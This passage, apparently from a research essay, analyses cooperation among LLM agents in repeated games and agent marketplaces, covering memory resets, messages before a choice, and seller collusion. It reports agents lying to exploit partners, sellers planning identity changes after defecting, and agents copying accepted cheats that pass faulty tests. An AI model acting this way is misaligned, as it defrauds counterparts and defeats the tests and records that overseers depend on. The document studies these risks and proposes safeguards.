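The five-party game could be the basis for a better test. Before their first game, some agents would learn that they will never meet again. Others would learn that another negotiation with the same parties will follow, with a δ of 0.2 or 0.9. Another group would learn that one will follow with a δ of 0.9, but with strangers who know nothing of their past. The penalty for delay within a game would stay the same for everyone. Since no agent has any history in the first game, differences in how agents play it could come only from what they expect.

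Agreement rates alone would not be enough, because honesty and toughness can move them in opposite directions. The experimenters know every agent's private scores, so they could also count false statements about priorities and refusals of deals above an agent's minimum. If agents weigh the future as theory describes, those with a δ of 0.9 and the same partners should lie less than the rest, and perhaps refuse more of these deals. If agents only react to the mention of another negotiation, those with a δ of 0.2 and those paired with strangers should behave the same way.

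## What follows for systems of deployed agents

Some deployed agents may not have a shadow of the future. An agent in a laboratory game usually has a partner, a record of earlier rounds and a score of its own. An agent that buys office supplies for a company may have none of these, because its session can end with the purchase, a new copy of the model may handle the next order, and the money belongs to the company.

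### Whose future it is

Anthropic's *Project Deal* was a one-week marketplace in which Claude agents bought and sold personal belongings for the company's San Francisco staff. ForkLog's *Anthropic tests an AI‑agent marketplace* reports that 69 employees took part in the trial, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Each had $100 to spend, and Claude first interviewed them about target prices and how they wanted their agent to negotiate. The agents closed 186 deals worth just over $4,000 without human input, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Ran a Marketplace and Bots Closed Every Deal*.

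Sixty-nine people form 2,346 possible pairs, so an agent would rarely have dealt with the same counterpart twice unless a few pairs did most of the trading. The employees, however, would keep seeing one another at work. Any shadow of the future therefore applied to the employees, and it could affect the agents only through what the employees said in their interviews.

Employees whose agents ran on Opus, Anthropic's stronger model, earned $2.68 more per item when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying than those whose agents ran on the weaker Haiku, according to VPN Central's *Claude AI Agents Closed 186 Deals in Anthropic Marketplace Experiment*. These differences were sizeable, since the average deal was worth about $22, but the employees with weaker agents did not clearly notice them. Bargaining well is not cheating, but someone who can't tell a bad deal from a good one also can't punish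 an agent that cheats.

When an agent acts for a person or firm, the δ that matters is the person's or firm's. A supermarket's purchasing agent may run for a minute, but the supermarket will need milk again next week. The prospect of future orders can restrain the agent only if the agent gives weight to them and the dairy can connect the agent's conduct with the supermarket. An agent instructed to get the lowest price today won't give weight to next week's order, and if the agent trades through a new anonymous account each time, the dairy can't connect its conduct with the supermarket.

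Some agents encounter each other with no prior relationship. In a test quoted in skybrian-links' *Patterns and problems in multiagent systems*, Anthropic told three copies of a Claude model to rewrite the same program on a shared machine, each in a different programming language. None of the copies knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic based the test on behaviour it had seen in real deployments. *Notes on patterns and problems in emerging multiagent*, a reader's summary of the same research, adds that agents don't treat other agents as peers with goals of their own. If so, an agent may not consider that another agent could retaliate.

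Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) predicts that interactions between agents will grow quickly, in institutions that rely on people supervising at human speed. If people can't check each interaction, cooperation depends more on whether an agent's counterparts can remember how it behaved and respond.

### What a reset does to deterrence

Suppose two agents play the usual Prisoner's Dilemma and one of them considers defecting once. With probability r, its partner punishes the defection forever. Otherwise the partner forgets it and both go back to cooperating. Steady cooperation is worth 3/(1 − δ), and a single defection is worth

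5 + δ[r × 1 + (1 − r) × 3]/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both by (1 − δ), cooperation is at least as good when

3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ(3 − 2r), which means r ≥ (1 − δ)/δ.

This is the earlier condition for defections that later partners may not hear about, solved for the probability instead of for δ.

A reset can also cut a punishment short. Let q be the probability that the record of past moves disappears after each round. A punishment then continues only if the game and the record both survive, which happens with probability δ(1 − q). The usual threshold, δ ≥ 0.5, becomes δ(1 − q) ≥ 0.5. The table shows how much of each kind of forgetting, taken separately, each relationship can withstand.

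| δ | Lowest chance of punishment (r) | Highest chance of a reset after each round (q) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 0.6 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 |

Cooperation can therefore survive a lot of forgetting in a long relationship. At a δ of 0.9, a one-in-nine chance of permanent punishment is enough to deter a self-interested agent from defecting. At 0.6, the chance has to be two in three, so an operator who wipes agents' memories between sessions could easily remove the deterrent.

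These figures assume that resets happen by accident. An agent that can change identity at will would do so straight after defecting, which makes r zero, and then no δ is high enough to sustain cooperation. Most of the GPT-4o sellers in Lei and colleagues' market described plans of this kind. An agent identifier, a lasting label that lets others link an agent's actions to one another, would help only if replacing it carried a penalty. If an agent that returns under a new name loses F points in the next round, cooperating is at least as good as defecting when δF ≥ 2. At a δ of 0.9, the penalty has to be about 2.2 points, and it would also fall on honest newcomers.

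What the identifier refers to also matters. Many unrelated users share a model, so a record attached to the model would punish all of them for what one did. A record attached to a single session disappears too soon to deter anything. The person or firm behind the agent lasts longer and bears the consequences, so they are the natural place for the record, though making it public would also expose much of what they buy and from whom.

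### Messages before a choice

Letting agents talk before they choose is easy and doesn't require lasting identities. But in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, a promise to cooperate doesn't change the incentive to defect, because defecting earns more whether or not the partner believes the promise.

Messages become useful when the game is repeated. Suppose each player chooses between grim trigger and constant defection for the whole game. At δ = 0.75, the row player's expected totals are as follows:

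| | Partner plays grim trigger | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|
| Play grim trigger | 12 | 3 |
| Always defect | 8 | 4 |

The best choice is now to match the partner, which makes the game a Stag Hunt. A believable message can establish whether the partner will cooperate. At δ = 0.25, constant defection earns more against either partner, about 5.3 rather than 4 against a cooperative one and 1.3 rather than 0.3 against a constant defector, so knowing what the partner will do doesn't change the best choice.

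A one-word message from each player is enough to get models to cooperate in an actual Stag Hunt. Madmoun and Lahlou (2025), in *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents*, had groups of four different models play the game with and without these messages. Cooperation rose from 0% to 96.7% with messages, and from 52% to 100% in groups made up of two pairs of related models.

*Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* is the largest test in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Pairs of small open models played ten rounds without knowing how many there would be. In one condition, each agent wrote one sentence before every round and read its partner's before choosing. With these messages, cooperation across the four models rose from 59% to 82%. The study also included a harmony game, where agents have no incentive to defect. The table gives cooperation rates in per cent.

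| Model | Dilemma, silent | Dilemma, messages | Harmony, silent | Harmony, messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 44 | 91 | 50 | 94 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 48 | 76 | 53 | 85 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 70 | 80 | 86 | 86 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 72 | 82 | 93 | 94 |

Most of the average gain comes from Qwen and Granite, and trust probably had little to do with it. Both gained about as much in the harmony game, where trust isn't needed, as in the dilemma. Without messages, 92% of Qwen's agents changed their move after every round, whatever the game, and messages largely stopped this. When the researchers replayed Qwen's choices with unrelated sentences such as "The sky is blue" in the prompt, its expected switching fell by 7 points, compared with 13 for a real message from the partner. Falcon and Gemma fit the theory better, since they gained about ten points in the dilemma and almost nothing in the harmony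 game.

Messages can also repair cooperation after a mistake. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, copies of Google's Gemma 3 12B played 30 rounds. The prompt gave a δ of 0.7, and the software reversed one move in ten at random. Each agent could send its partner a sentence to read before the next choice. Agents with no special instructions returned to cooperation after mutual defection 22% of the time with messages and 9% without. They broke about 1% of their promises to cooperate, while agents told to deceive broke 84%. The deceivers gained little from lying because their partners stopped cooperating.

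The result was very different in groups of four, where each agent either harvested apples or cleaned up the pollution that stopped them growing. A deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 3.8 apples a round without messages and 7.1 with them, while the average for each benevolent agent fell from 2.1 to 1.4. The deceiver often promised to clean and then harvested. The others couldn't stop it from benefiting from their cleaning without letting the pollution build up for everyone.

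Madmoun and Lahlou found a similar drawback in a public goods game where players could pay to punish one another. Messages raised contributions from 48% to 71%, but average payoffs fell from 184 tokens to 128, because agents that announced good intentions attracted both free-riders and punishment. Payoffs rose only when the researchers increased the multiplier on contributions from 1.6 to 4. With four players sharing the pot equally, a multiplier of 4 gives contributors back every token they put in, so they lose nothing by contributing.

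Mixing models adds another risk, which is that one model can earn far less than the others. Shi and colleagues put one Llama 4 Maverick agent among four GPT-5.2 agents in their ten-round game about splitting a restaurant bill. Llama averaged 0.82 points a round and the GPT agents 2.37. Among four Claude Opus 4.6 agents, Llama averaged 0.02 and the Claude agents 2.62. Llama tended to order a cheap meal when the others announced cheap meals, and the others then ordered expensive ones. The gap lasted all ten rounds. Groups of Claude and GPT had no such gap, and within a few rounds they were announcing their orders truthfully. But honest messages did not lead them to cooperate. They still ordered expensive meals and earned 2 points each, when they would have earned 3 each if everyone had ordered cheap ones.

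In *CoopEval*, repeated play with a fixed partner raised cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma from 10% to 77% without any messages. Messages added 23 points in the ten-round games, but those games were already repeated, used much weaker models and started with more cooperation, so the two figures don't show whether messages or repetition works better. A fair comparison would test one-shot games and repeated games with δ below and above the threshold, each with and without messages. In theory, messages should add little in the one-shot game or below the threshold, and most above it. Until someone runs that test, messages seem more useful for supporting repeated interaction between two parties than for replacing it.

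### Bad conduct that spreads through contact

Continued contact also exposes agents to one another's bad habits. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on agents that wrote programs. Each problem came with a faulty test that correct code would fail. Agents had instructions not to write code just to pass a test, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if its code passed the faulty test.

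When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a file of one another's earlier work, with each piece automatically labeled as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that could see a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, but the effect also appeared in the other OpenAI models and two small open ones. The exception was Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

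Vaid offers two explanations. The "accepted" label may act as permission, or the teammate's code may show how to pass. Both seem to matter. In a test that changed only the label, agents copied the same cheat far more often when it was labeled "accepted". But when an AI reviewer rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of the 172 agents that saw one still cheated.

Copying fell only from 96% to 68% when the file included a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate. Most agents still copied, so they either did not expect the same penalty or gave it little weight.

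The effect of a warning depended heavily on its timing. After an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label in the file, and 82% cheated when it was labeled "accepted". In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, cheating reached 30% after three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent and 12% when they posted warnings.

Memory resets let a defector escape punishment, but they can also limit the spread of cheating. In one experiment, agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to a second problem with an empty file. When they continued in the same conversation, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of agents whose first file had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, 39% cheated if the first agent had seen the accepted cheat and 32% if its file had been empty.

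These results count against a simple rule that agents should stay in contact for as long as possible. They don't test the shadow of the future, because Vaid's agents gained nothing by pleasing a teammate and the experiments did not vary how long the agents expected to work together.

### Whether to announce the end

If an operator hides when a relationship will end, the agents can't tell when defection becomes safe. That would matter for a model like Gemini 3 Pro, which stopped cooperating in an announced last round, but not for models that cooperate to the end anyway.

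Developers have good reasons to tell agents when their interaction will end. Agents sharing a resource need to know which month is the last to use it well, and concealing the end of a contract from a business partner may be dishonest. If the end is uncertain, developers can give its probability in the prompt. If it is fixed, they can require a deposit to discourage cheating in the last exchange.

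There is strong evidence that some current models exploit a known last round. Other models ignore the announcement of a last round, so the advice to leave the end open is less well supported as a general rule.

### How much history to show

In theory, an agent that remembers only the last two rounds can deter a self-interested partner from defecting as well as an agent with an unlimited history can. Suppose the agent defects whenever its partner defected in either of those rounds, and otherwise cooperates. A partner that defects once and then cooperates earns 5, 0 and 0 over three rounds instead of 3, 3 and 3. Cooperating throughout is better when 3 + 3δ + 3δ² ≥ 5, which requires δ of at least about 0.46. Deterring a partner from defecting forever still requires the usual δ of at least 0.5.

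The experiments on long memory also favour short windows, though mostly in smaller open models. But with a short window, a patient cheat can wait until its last offence is no longer in it, and some frauds show up only over many transactions. An operator could keep the full log for auditors and show the agent a short window with a factual summary of anything serious.

The content of a summary may matter more than its length. In another of Madmoun and Lahlou's experiments, agents played several short games before a longer one, and a separate model wrote them strategic lessons from each. They earned 154 tokens in the final game, compared with 212 for agents that had played no earlier games. When the researchers replaced the lessons with bland advice, the agents earned 251. Defecting made sense in the early games, and the lessons led agents to expect betrayal in the final game, where cooperation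 could have earned them more.

Vaid's results suggest keeping rejected cheats out of the shared record as well, but Vaid left testing this for future research. Leaving them out could also hide a warning, so the log for auditors should keep them.

### Fixed partners and enforceable agreements

Among the measures that need no outside enforcement, keeping the same partners has the best experimental support. In *CoopEval*, it worked much better than giving new partners a record of past play, and experiments with people also favour fixed pairs.

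But a buyer that can't leave a fixed partner must accept high prices, and cheating may spread within a team that never changes. A system could keep partners together by default and let either side leave after a breach. That would preserve most of the shadow of the future, since each side could still punish a breach by leaving, but none of the experiments described here compared this arrangement with permanent pairing.

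Enforceable agreements did even better in *CoopEval*, and because they need no shared future, they suit exchanges between strangers and final transactions. Outside a simulation, however, someone has to verify what happened, hold the money and settle disputes. Agents can also sign bad contracts, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did in the public goods game. There is good evidence that capable models can use such agreements when enforcement is perfect and free, but little evidence about what happens when it is slow or mistaken. A sensible first use would therefore be small transactions where software can check delivery.

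### Keeping sellers from colluding

Almost every measure that helps a buyer and a supplier trust each other can also help two suppliers fix prices. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (2026) warns that messages carry this risk, and *CoopEval* gives a similar warning about cooperation that ignores the interests of outsiders.

A marketplace can apply these measures selectively, giving buyers and sellers lasting identities and records of past deals while denying rival sellers a private channel or a shared memory. It can also delay showing sellers their rivals' prices. In Keppo and colleagues' market, sellers charged less when one of them couldn't see the other's prices. But buyers need current prices to shop around, and a rival's agent can see any price that every buyer can see.

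Requiring rival sellers to run different models is less promising, since two sellers running different models still kept prices high in Keppo and colleagues' study. An instruction not to collude worked very well on GPT-5-mini, but that result comes from one model in one simulated market. All this evidence comes from simulations with a handful of sellers. Marketplace operators should therefore monitor the prices customers pay, because a high rate of cooperation among selling agents could mean they are colluding.

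### Testing each new version

Affonso found large swings in cooperation from one generation of a model to the next, so operators should repeat their tests whenever they change the model.

A useful test puts δ on both sides of the cooperation threshold. With the usual payoffs, it could use values of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.9. Repeating those values with payoffs that move the threshold to 0.2 or 0.8 would check that the model isn't just reacting to how long the game sounds. Rivals can exploit a model that cooperates at every δ. If a model defects at every δ, the operator can't make it cooperate just by telling it that the relationship will be long.

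The number of games at each value of δ also matters. With 50 independent games, the difference between two cooperation rates near 50% is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way, and with 200 games by about 10. Many models give nearly the same answer whenever they get the same prompt, so the games should also vary the wording, the labels and the story.

Tests of single agents would have missed much of what Vaid found, since the same model rarely cheated alone but nearly always cheated after seeing cheating accepted. Shi and colleagues recommend testing the actual mixture of models before deployment. An operator could add to these tests a partner that defects once by mistake, a partner that lies, an announced last round, and a memory reset halfway through. The case for testing is stronger than for any of the design choices above, because differences between models are the only result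 that recurs in almost every experiment.
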